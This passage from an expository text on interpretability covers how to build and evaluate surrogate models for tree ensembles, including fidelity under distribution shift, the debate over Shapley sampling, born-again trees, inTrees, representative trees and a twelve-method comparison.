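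*R*² depends on how much the oracle's outputs vary across the test rows. If the surrogate is typically off by 5 percentage points of risk and the oracle's outputs have a standard deviation of 20 points, *R*² is 1 − 25/400 = 0.94. In a clinic where the outputs have a standard deviation of only 7 points, the same errors give an *R*² of 0.49. Reporting the typical error alongside *R*² is safer.

### Rows from another population

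Suppose a tree has 95% fidelity overall but agrees with the ensemble on only 40% of patients under 40, who are rare at the hospital. If a new clinic opens and a fifth of the patients now come from this group, with the rest as before, fidelity drops to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If an explanation's overall loss is within ε of the loss of the model it explains, and its average excess loss in some region is at least δ, then moving a share λ of the population into that region makes the overall excess loss at least λδ − ε. The result applies to surrogates if the oracle's labels are treated as the true outcomes. In the example, it guarantees an excess of at least 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 7 points, and the actual excess is 16. Any surrogate simpler than its oracle disagrees with it somewhere, so no such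 surrogate is faithful under every distribution. How much this matters depends on how likely the population is to move toward the region where they disagree.

Eshbaugh tested a surrogate outside its training range using California house prices. The network and its linear surrogate were both trained only on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's *R*² with the network was about 0.65 on new rows from that range and on the richest 10%, but only 0.289 on the poorest 10%. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly nonlinear for low incomes, though some of the drop could come from less varied predictions there. Among the richest 10%, the surrogate predicted actual prices better than the network did. The network had become less accurate in that group while the surrogate's fidelity held steady, so checking fidelity alone would have missed the change.

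In a test by Craven, a surrogate held up well under new conditions. The oracle was a neural network that Crites and Barto had trained to decide whether each of four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building should stop or continue. Craven ran it for 30 simulated hours with only downward traffic, recorded 16,623 states and decisions, and gave them to Trepan as training rows. The resulting tree had four tests with 14 conditions in total. He then recorded new runs under three traffic patterns.

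| Traffic | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only, as in training | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down and twice as much up | 91.9% |

Fidelity was slightly higher under the traffic patterns that Trepan hadn't seen. We can't tell whether the tree really matched the network better there, because a change in how often the network chose to stop could also have raised fidelity. All the test states came from runs in which the network controlled the elevators. If the tree controlled them, its different decisions would leave cars and passengers in different places, producing states that none of these runs contained. Someone who wants to replace the network with the tree, not just explain it, would need to measure fidelity on those states as well.

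### Disagreements that cost little

The elevator network estimates the long-run value of stopping and of continuing, based on how long passengers wait, and takes the action with the higher estimate. When Craven plotted these estimates for a sample of states, the disagreements between the tree and the network clustered tightly where the two values were almost equal. When one estimate was clearly higher, the tree nearly always chose that action. An error rate of about one in ten therefore makes the tree look worse than it is, at least for someone who wants to know what the network does when its estimates clearly differ.

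Craven saw a similar pattern with a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. He used Trepan to build a tree describing whether the network predicted a rise or a fall for the next day. The tree's first test brought fidelity to nearly 80%, and further tests hardly improved it, which Craven called disappointing. But when he simulated trading on the predictions over the 216 test days, with a small charge for each change of direction, the tree's running profit closely followed the network's. The best tree learned directly from the data earned about ten percentage points less. Craven's explanation is that the network's predictions clustered around zero, so many switched between "up" and "down" on tiny differences. The tree missed many of these switches but captured the large predicted moves.

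The trading result is weaker evidence than the elevator plots. At 80% fidelity, the tree and the network disagreed on about 43 of the 216 days, and exactly one of them was right on each of those days. Since their accuracies were 60.6% and 61.6%, the tree must have been right on nearly half of the 43. Its gains and losses relative to the network would therefore have partly cancelled, even if the network's predictions on those days had been far from zero.

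Craven suggests a third class, "either", for states where the oracle's output does not strongly favour one class. This is easy with a forest because its votes show how close each decision was. Suppose the vote is closer than 60 to 40 for 150 of 1,000 patients, and the tree disagrees with the forest on 60 of those and on 20 of the other 850. Overall fidelity is 92%, but it is 60% for the close votes and almost 98% for the rest. The analyst should fix the cut-off before looking at the disagreements, since a wide enough "either" class would hide any failure. In medicine, the close cases may also be the ones that most need explaining.

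### Rows that could not occur

All the test rows so far could have come from real life. The plain sampler also produces rows that describe pregnant men, and researchers disagree about whether a model's output for such rows belongs in an explanation of it. They have mostly argued about feature importance, which gives each feature a score. Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures how much worse the predictions become. Shapley values divide the credit for a single prediction among the features by keeping some of the row's values and filling in the others from a distribution. Marginal sampling ignores the kept values when it fills in the others, while conditional sampling uses only values that occur alongside them.

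Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object that shuffling forces a model to extrapolate. They trained forests on 200 rows with two features whose correlation was 0.9, where the outcome depended only on *x*<sub>1</sub>. Where there was data, the forests' output followed *x*<sub>1</sub>. But almost no training rows had a high *x*<sub>1</sub> and a low *x*<sub>2</sub>, so each tree's prediction in that corner was an average from one end of the data or the other. The output there also varied with *x*<sub>2</sub>, so shuffling made *x*<sub>2</sub> look important. Neural networks' outputs in the empty corners varied widely from one training run to the next. The final version of the paper is *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021).

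The reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes a feature of the world from the number entered into the model. A patient's real cholesterol is related to the patient's other characteristics, but anyone can change the number entered without changing the other inputs. An explanation of the model concerns the effect of these numbers. On this view, Hooker and Mentch's forests did use *x*<sub>2</sub> in the empty corners, and a score that reflects this is correct. The two sides can therefore agree on what the forests compute, but they disagree on whether the forests' behaviour in those corners is worth explaining.

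Hooker and Mentch object to the rows that a plain sampler would use, not to surrogates themselves. They list distillation into a simpler model among their recommended alternatives to shuffling. The objection is stronger for a small surrogate than for importance scores, because every test the surrogate uses on the corners leaves one fewer for real patients.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give an example of extrapolation. A regression model with interactions between features explained about 92% of the variation in Boston house prices on test data. To compute Shapley values for a house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the software had to query the model on altered versions of the house, and the model predicted a price of around −1,000 for one of them. The effect on a random forest was much smaller. A forest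 that averages training outcomes can't predict outside their range, which limits the size of its errors but also makes them harder to notice. Given a row describing a pregnant man, for example, a forest still predicts "disease" or "healthy", as it would for anyone else.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) calls the use of such outputs a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". In one experiment, each row held 20 noisy readings of the same hidden yes-or-no value. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, five readings had the opposite value. An isolation forest, an ensemble that detects outliers, classified every row correctly. Yet marginal Shapley values failed to rank those five readings highest for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two-thirds at the highest noise level, because mixing values from different rows turned ordinary rows into outliers.

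The plain sampler would do even worse with this oracle. It draws the 20 readings separately, so they would almost never agree, and the forest would presumably label nearly every row an outlier. A surrogate that always predicts "outlier" would then have almost 100% fidelity on synthetic rows and 1% on real ones.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The two versions gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Marginal Shapley values gave sex no importance in the adjusted network, whereas conditional ones were similar for both. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes more generally that one can often get a desired explanation by changing a model's outputs only outside the data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley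 Values* that a dishonest owner could use this to hide bias. The same trick would work on a surrogate fitted to synthetic rows if the oracle could distinguish them from real ones. But a surrogate, unlike an importance score, makes predictions, so low fidelity on held-out real rows would expose the trick.

Conditional sampling has a weakness too, because it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues take a model that outputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, and data in which *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are always equal, each being 1 half the time. For a row where both are 1, the expected output is 1/2 before either value is known. Learning that *x*<sub>2</sub> is 1 raises it to 1, because *x*<sub>1</sub> must then be 1 too. Learning *x*<sub>2</sub> after *x*<sub>1</sub> adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so *x*<sub>2</sub> gets a credit of 1/4,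 whereas marginal sampling gives it zero.

This argument applies fully to surrogates. On real rows, a tree that tests *x*<sub>1</sub> and a tree that tests *x*<sub>2</sub> both have 100% fidelity to this model. On rows whose features are sampled independently, the tree on *x*<sub>1</sub> still has 100% fidelity, but the tree on *x*<sub>2</sub> has only 50%. We can therefore use impossible rows, but not real ones, to find out which of two duplicate features the oracle uses.

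Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with marginal Shapley values than with conditional ones. However, the test favours marginal sampling because both change one input while leaving related ones alone, which real applicants often can't do. In their other example, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and conditional Shapley values found more of the 40. That result matters less for surrogates because the aim was to learn about biology, not the model.

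The right test rows depend on the hospital's purpose. To describe how the ensemble behaves on its patients, the hospital needs held-out real rows. To learn what happens when a clerk enters a patient's weight in the wrong unit, it needs rows with exactly that mistake and a separate fidelity figure for them. Neither purpose requires drawing every feature independently. Janzing and colleagues don't recommend that either, because they keep the dependence among the features they fill in. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant of Shapley values that draws each of those features separately, as the plain sampler does, and warns that this makes unrealistic rows more common. The analysts in its study still rated that variant the clearest, so an explanation can be clear even when it is based on the least realistic rows.

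The dispute is still open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) presents marginal and conditional Shapley values as answers to different questions, the first about forcing a feature to a value and the second about observing it. Two of Janzing's co-authors, in a paper with Taufiq, have moved partway toward the critics' position. They still set features by intervention, but they train a classifier to recognise plausible rows and average the model's output over only those rows.

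An analyst could apply the same filter to a surrogate's training data by drawing rows from the marginals and discarding implausible ones, such as pregnant men. Unusual but possible patients would then be more common than in real life, which helps to separate correlated features. The filter can't help when two features are exact duplicates, such as weight in kilograms and in pounds, because every row that separates them is impossible. To find out which of the two columns a forest uses, the analyst has to submit such rows anyway or look at the tests in the forest's trees.

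## Reading a forest's own trees instead of querying it

An analyst who can read the tests in a forest's trees can find out without synthetic rows which features the forest uses, and can also build a surrogate from those trees.

### One tree that matches the forest everywhere

A forest's prediction can change only at a threshold in one of its trees. Suppose a forest has two stumps, which are trees with a single test each. One votes for disease if cholesterol is above 240, the other votes for disease if age is over 60, and a tie counts as healthy. The two thresholds divide all possible patients into four cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same prediction.

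| | Cholesterol 240 or lower | Cholesterol above 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Age over 60 | Healthy (tie) | Disease |
| Age 60 or under | Healthy | Healthy (tie) |

These four predictions describe the forest completely, whatever real patients are like. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, use such cells to find the smallest single tree that makes the same prediction as the forest for every possible input. (Breiman and Shang's earlier born-again trees only approximate the ensemble.)

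Their algorithm is a dynamic programme, which solves small problems first and combines the answers. It works on regions, which are rectangular blocks of neighbouring cells. The example has nine: four single cells, four pairs and the whole square. Let Φ(*R*) be the smallest depth of a tree that matches the forest throughout region *R*. If all the cells in *R* have the same class, Φ(*R*) is 0. Otherwise

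Φ(*R*) = 1 + min max(Φ(*R*<sub>left</sub>), Φ(*R*<sub>right</sub>))

where the minimum is over all ways to split *R* at a threshold. Splitting the whole square at a cholesterol of 240 leaves one column that is entirely healthy, with Φ = 0, and one mixed column, with Φ = 1. The best tree therefore has depth 2. It tests cholesterol first, then age for patients above 240.

The number of regions grows very quickly with the number of features and thresholds. If feature *j* has *h*<sub>*j*</sub> thresholds, there are ∏(*h*<sub>*j*</sub> + 1) cells and ∏(*h*<sub>*j*</sub> + 1)(*h*<sub>*j*</sub> + 2)/2 regions. With 13 features and ten thresholds each, there are about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> cells and 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> regions. The algorithm stores each answer for reuse and skips most regions. For example, as a threshold moves up, the region to its left grows and the depth of the tree it needs never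 decreases, while the region to its right shrinks and the depth it needs never increases. A binary search can therefore find the best threshold without trying them all.

No shortcut of this kind is likely to work for every forest. Domingos suspected in 1997 that finding the smallest equivalent tree was intractable, and Vidal and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard, whether size means depth or number of leaves. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether *k* clauses can all be true at once. Each clause has three yes-or-no conditions and is true if at least one of them holds. The proof turns each clause into a tree that votes "yes" when the clause is true, then adds *k* − 1 trees that always vote "no", so "yes" wins only if all *k* clauses are true. The smallest equivalent tree is therefore a single "no" leaf exactly when the clauses cannot all be true at once. Even checking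 that a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard.

Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on forests of ten trees, each at most three tests deep. The table gives averages over ten training sets when the aim was to minimise the number of leaves.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Seconds to find the exact tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 23 | 1,381 |
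| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 | 11 | 0.10 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 39 | 12 | 0.23 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 12 | 6 | 0.01 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 31 | 18 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 14 | 6 |

The pulsar tree describes its forest perfectly and is small enough to read. The breast-cancer tree, with 890 leaves, is far too large to read. There were only about 615 training patients, so at least 275 of its leaves contain none of them. Like a surrogate fitted to independently sampled rows, an exact tree includes tests for feature combinations that may never occur, such as pregnant men.

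The pruning step removes every split that has no training rows on one side. The pruned tree still matches the forest on every training row, but it may not match it on new ones. Vidal and colleagues didn't report its fidelity on new rows, but its average accuracy was almost the same as the forest's (80.3% against 80.4%). Pruning makes the tree depend on the data again, since it keeps only the splits that separate training rows.

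These forests were also tiny; a typical forest has hundreds of trees, often grown much deeper. The running time also rises exponentially with the number of features. For larger problems, Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version whose tree still matches the forest exactly but may not be the smallest possible. In each region, it picks 1,000 cells at random and chooses the split with the highest information gain. If all 1,000 cells have the same class, an integer-programming solver either proves that the whole region has that class or finds an exception. On the breast cancer dataset, this took about one second instead of 23 minutes, but the tree had 48% more leaves.

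Like Trepan, this version fits a tree to labelled random points, but it takes the thresholds from the forest and can prove that a leaf is pure.

Related work keeps an ensemble but makes it smaller. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Emine and colleagues (2025) remove trees and reweight the rest without changing any prediction. Their algorithm repeatedly searches for an input on which the original and pruned ensembles disagree, then adds a constraint that rules out the disagreement. In 2026, Yajima and Matsui relaxed the requirement so that predictions have to match only on plausible inputs, which allows more pruning. The pruned ensemble is easier to store and run, but a reader still has to combine several trees.

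### Choosing rules from the forest

Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, turns a forest into a short list of rules. The method, inTrees, works as follows.

1. Collect the conditions along the paths of the forest's trees, up to a maximum length.
2. Give each set of conditions the most common true class among all the training rows that satisfy it. (The forest's own classes are less reliable, because each tree saw only part of the data.)
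3. Shorten each rule. If a rule is wrong on 10% of the rows it covers, and dropping one condition raises this to 10.4%, the relative increase is only 4% and the condition goes. If the error would rise to 20%, the condition stays.
4. Select a small set of rules that don't duplicate one another, with a penalty for long ones.
5. Build an ordered list. Take the rule with the lowest error, set aside the rows it covers, and repeat until a default class does better than any remaining rule.

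In Deng's example, a coach picks ten of 20 players, and the team wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 is in it. Knowing about player 1 alone doesn't help, because the chance of winning is 10/19 whether or not that player is picked. For a tree learner that chooses one test at a time, testing either player first therefore has no immediate benefit. A forest of 100 trees fitted to 100 such teams contained 1,835 different sets of conditions, and inTrees reduced them to two correct rules and a default.

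The lists had a significantly lower error rate than a single tree on 13 of 20 real data sets and a significantly higher one on five. The largest gain was on tic-tac-toe positions, where the error fell from 9.4% to 0.2%. On heart disease, the list and the tree were about equal, at 22.4% and 21.9%. Like CMM, inTrees fits its rules to the true classes, and Deng measured accuracy instead of fidelity.

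### Choosing or building a representative tree

A simpler option is to show the reader one of the forest's own trees. Banerjee, Ding and Noone (2012) proposed using the most representative tree, the one with the smallest average distance to all the others. Kronziel argues in *Artificial Representative Trees as Interpretable Surrogates for Random Forests* that such a tree is appealing because the reader sees an actual part of the forest rather than a similar model.

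There are several ways to measure the distance between two trees. One compares which features they test and how near the root, as *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* explains. In tree *i*, feature *v* gets the score

*U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) = (1/*L*<sub>*i*</sub>) Σ 1/2<sup>*l*−1</sup>

where the sum covers all tests on *v*, *l* is the level of the test (1 for the root) and *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the deepest level. The distance between two trees is Σ<sub>*v*</sub> (*U*<sub>*i*</sub>(*v*) − *U*<sub>*j*</sub>(*v*))².

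Consider three trees with two tests each.

| Tree | First test | Second test | *U*(ECG) | *U*(cholesterol) | *U*(age) | Average distance to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ECG | Cholesterol | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | Cholesterol | ECG | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | ECG | Age | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Tree 1 is the most representative. The measure ignores thresholds and classes, so two trees that test the same features at the same levels have a distance of zero even if they always give opposite predictions.

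Laabs, Kronziel and colleagues warn in *Construction of Artificial Most Representative Trees by Minimizing Tree-Based Distance Measures* that a selected tree can mislead because its early tests may be uninformative. If five of 100 features matter and each test uses one of only ten randomly drawn features, 58% of the trees have no useful feature available at the root. Averaging over hundreds of trees hides this problem, but a reader who sees one tree can't tell which tests are there by chance.

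Laabs and colleagues build an artificial representative tree. Starting at the root, the algorithm tries splits that occur in the forest and adds the one that brings the new tree closest to the forest's trees. It stops when further splits no longer bring the tree closer. The analyst can restrict the algorithm to features that pass an importance test, which keeps most noise out.

One tree may still leave out much of what the forest does. The clustering study sorted a forest's 500 trees into up to ten groups of similar trees and represented each group with either a tree selected from it or an artificial one. Larger sets of these trees generally matched the forest better. On most of the 19 real data sets, selected trees matched it more closely than artificial ones, which had fewer leaves. In larger sets, randomly picked trees often matched the forest almost as well as selected ones, so much of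 the improvement came from averaging more trees. Building artificial trees took about 12 minutes, while selecting existing ones took less than a second.

### Twelve methods on the same forests

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods on forests of 500 trees. They used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 real data sets with ten-fold cross-validation. Of the real data sets, 39 were for classification and 28 for regression.

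| Method | What it learns from | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Forest's predictions | A weighted sum of features |
| CART, CTree, MOB | Forest's predictions | A tree |
| GUIDE, SLIM | Forest's predictions | A tree with a linear model in each leaf |
| SIRUS, node harvest, RuleFit | Forest's predictions | A weighted set of rules |
| inTrees | Forest's trees and true outcomes | An ordered list of rules |
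| Most representative tree | Forest's trees | One of those trees |
| Artificial representative tree | Forest's trees and true outcomes | A new tree |

SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit began as ways to predict outcomes directly. When used as a surrogate, each grows a new collection of trees on the predictions of the forest it explains and takes its rules from those trees rather than from the forest itself. SIRUS allows only a few thresholds per feature so that the same paths recur, and keeps the most frequent ones. Node harvest predicts with a weighted average of all the selected rules that apply to a row. RuleFit turns each rule into a yes-or-no feature and fits a regression to these and the original features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Liu and colleagues, who built the income ensemble in the first section, point out that RuleFit can drop rules but not shorten them; their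 own method does both.

Mairhöfer and colleagues measured similarity to the forest in two ways. Prediction similarity is fidelity on test rows or, for numeric outcomes, the typical difference in predictions. Structural similarity compares the features that the surrogate uses with those that each tree in the forest uses. For example, if there are ten features, the surrogate uses three, a tree uses four and they share two, they differ on three of the ten. The surrogate's score is the average difference across all the trees, and lower is better. This measure favours the most representative tree because it was selected from the forest for its typical use of features.

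No method was best at everything. The next table shows which ones ranked best on the real data sets.

| Aim | Numerical outcome | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's predictions | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree and CART |
| Use the same features | Most representative tree, then SIRUS | Most representative tree, then inTrees |
| Keep the surrogate small | Artificial representative tree | Artificial representative tree, with CTree close |
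| Predict the true outcome | SLIM | inTrees |
| Run quickly | CART | CART |

SLIM matched the forest's numerical predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 data sets. A plain linear model was among the best three on 14. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the linear model when it does about as well as SLIM, because one set of weights is easier to interpret than a different set in each leaf.

For classification, the best method depended on the data set. On average, inTrees matched the forest best on the 13 smallest data sets and on the 13 with the most features. CTree did best on the 13 with the fewest features, and CART on the 13 largest. Only half of the methods supported classification in the software the study used.

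The simulations show how much the two kinds of similarity can differ. In one simulation, eight of 100 features affected a numerical outcome and the other 92 were noise.

| Method | Useful features in the surrogate | Noise features in the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Most representative tree | 8 of 8 | 92 of 92 |
| Linear model | 8 of 8 | 22 of 92 |
| Node harvest | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| SIRUS | 6 of 8 | 0 |
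| RuleFit | 5 of 8 | 0 |

The most representative tree used features most like the forest did, but its predictions differed most from the forest's. It had 671 tests, too many to read. Node harvest matched the forest's predictions best and used no noise features, but it can also be long, with up to 103 tests in the simulations. On a simulated version of Deng's team problem, RuleFit had the highest fidelity but relied on noticeably different features from the forest, so its rules would have been a poor guide to how the forest works.

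Artificial representative trees were consistently short, with three or four tests for numerical outcomes and two to five for classes. Most other trees and rule lists had fewer than ten. Running time was rarely a problem on the simulated data, where the slowest method had a median of 2.6 minutes. On real data, however, node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets, and artificial representative trees exceeded the 24-hour limit every time on two large ones.

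### Why the comparison doesn't test marginal sampling

Every surrogate that learned from the forest's predictions used its predictions on the training rows. Mairhöfer and colleagues drew no synthetic rows, so their results don't show whether sampling from marginals would have helped or harmed any of these methods.

More training rows might have helped. For one of the heart-disease data sets, each forest was trained on about 267 patients. Each leaf of a tree had to contain at least a tenth of the training rows, so the algorithm could have chosen a test near the bottom of the tree using data from as few as 54 patients.

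The forests may also have mostly reproduced the true outcomes of their training rows, as fully grown forests do. Mairhöfer and colleagues report a minimum node size of 10% of the training rows, which should prevent this. But one of their selected trees had 330 tests after training on 1,000 rows. At most ten nodes per level can have 100 rows each, so the tree would need more than 30 levels. The forests may have been larger than the stated setting implies. If so, the surrogates were fitted to labels close to the true outcomes, which might help explain why inTrees, which uses the true classes, scored so well on fidelity. In one simulation with noisy digits, an ordinary tree fitted to the true classes agreed with the forest more often than any of the surrogates.

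### When queries are the only option

These methods need an ensemble made of trees. If a hospital's ensemble combines a forest, a neural network and a logistic regression by majority vote, the analyst can read the forest, but it has only one of the three votes. The other two models have no thresholds to collect. A logistic regression adds up weighted features, so its prediction can change at a cholesterol of 220 for one patient and 260 for another, depending on their other measurements. Vidal and colleagues consider an exact match typically unachievable for neural networks. An ensemble made entirely of networks, like the one for telephone faults in Craven's thesis, has no trees to read.

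A forest's trees aren't always available to read. A company that sells a diagnostic model may let a hospital submit patient data and receive predictions without revealing the trees. The hospital then can't extract rules or select a representative tree, and it can't prove that a surrogate matches the model on every input. It can still use the model to label real or synthetic rows and measure the surrogate's fidelity on held-out patients.
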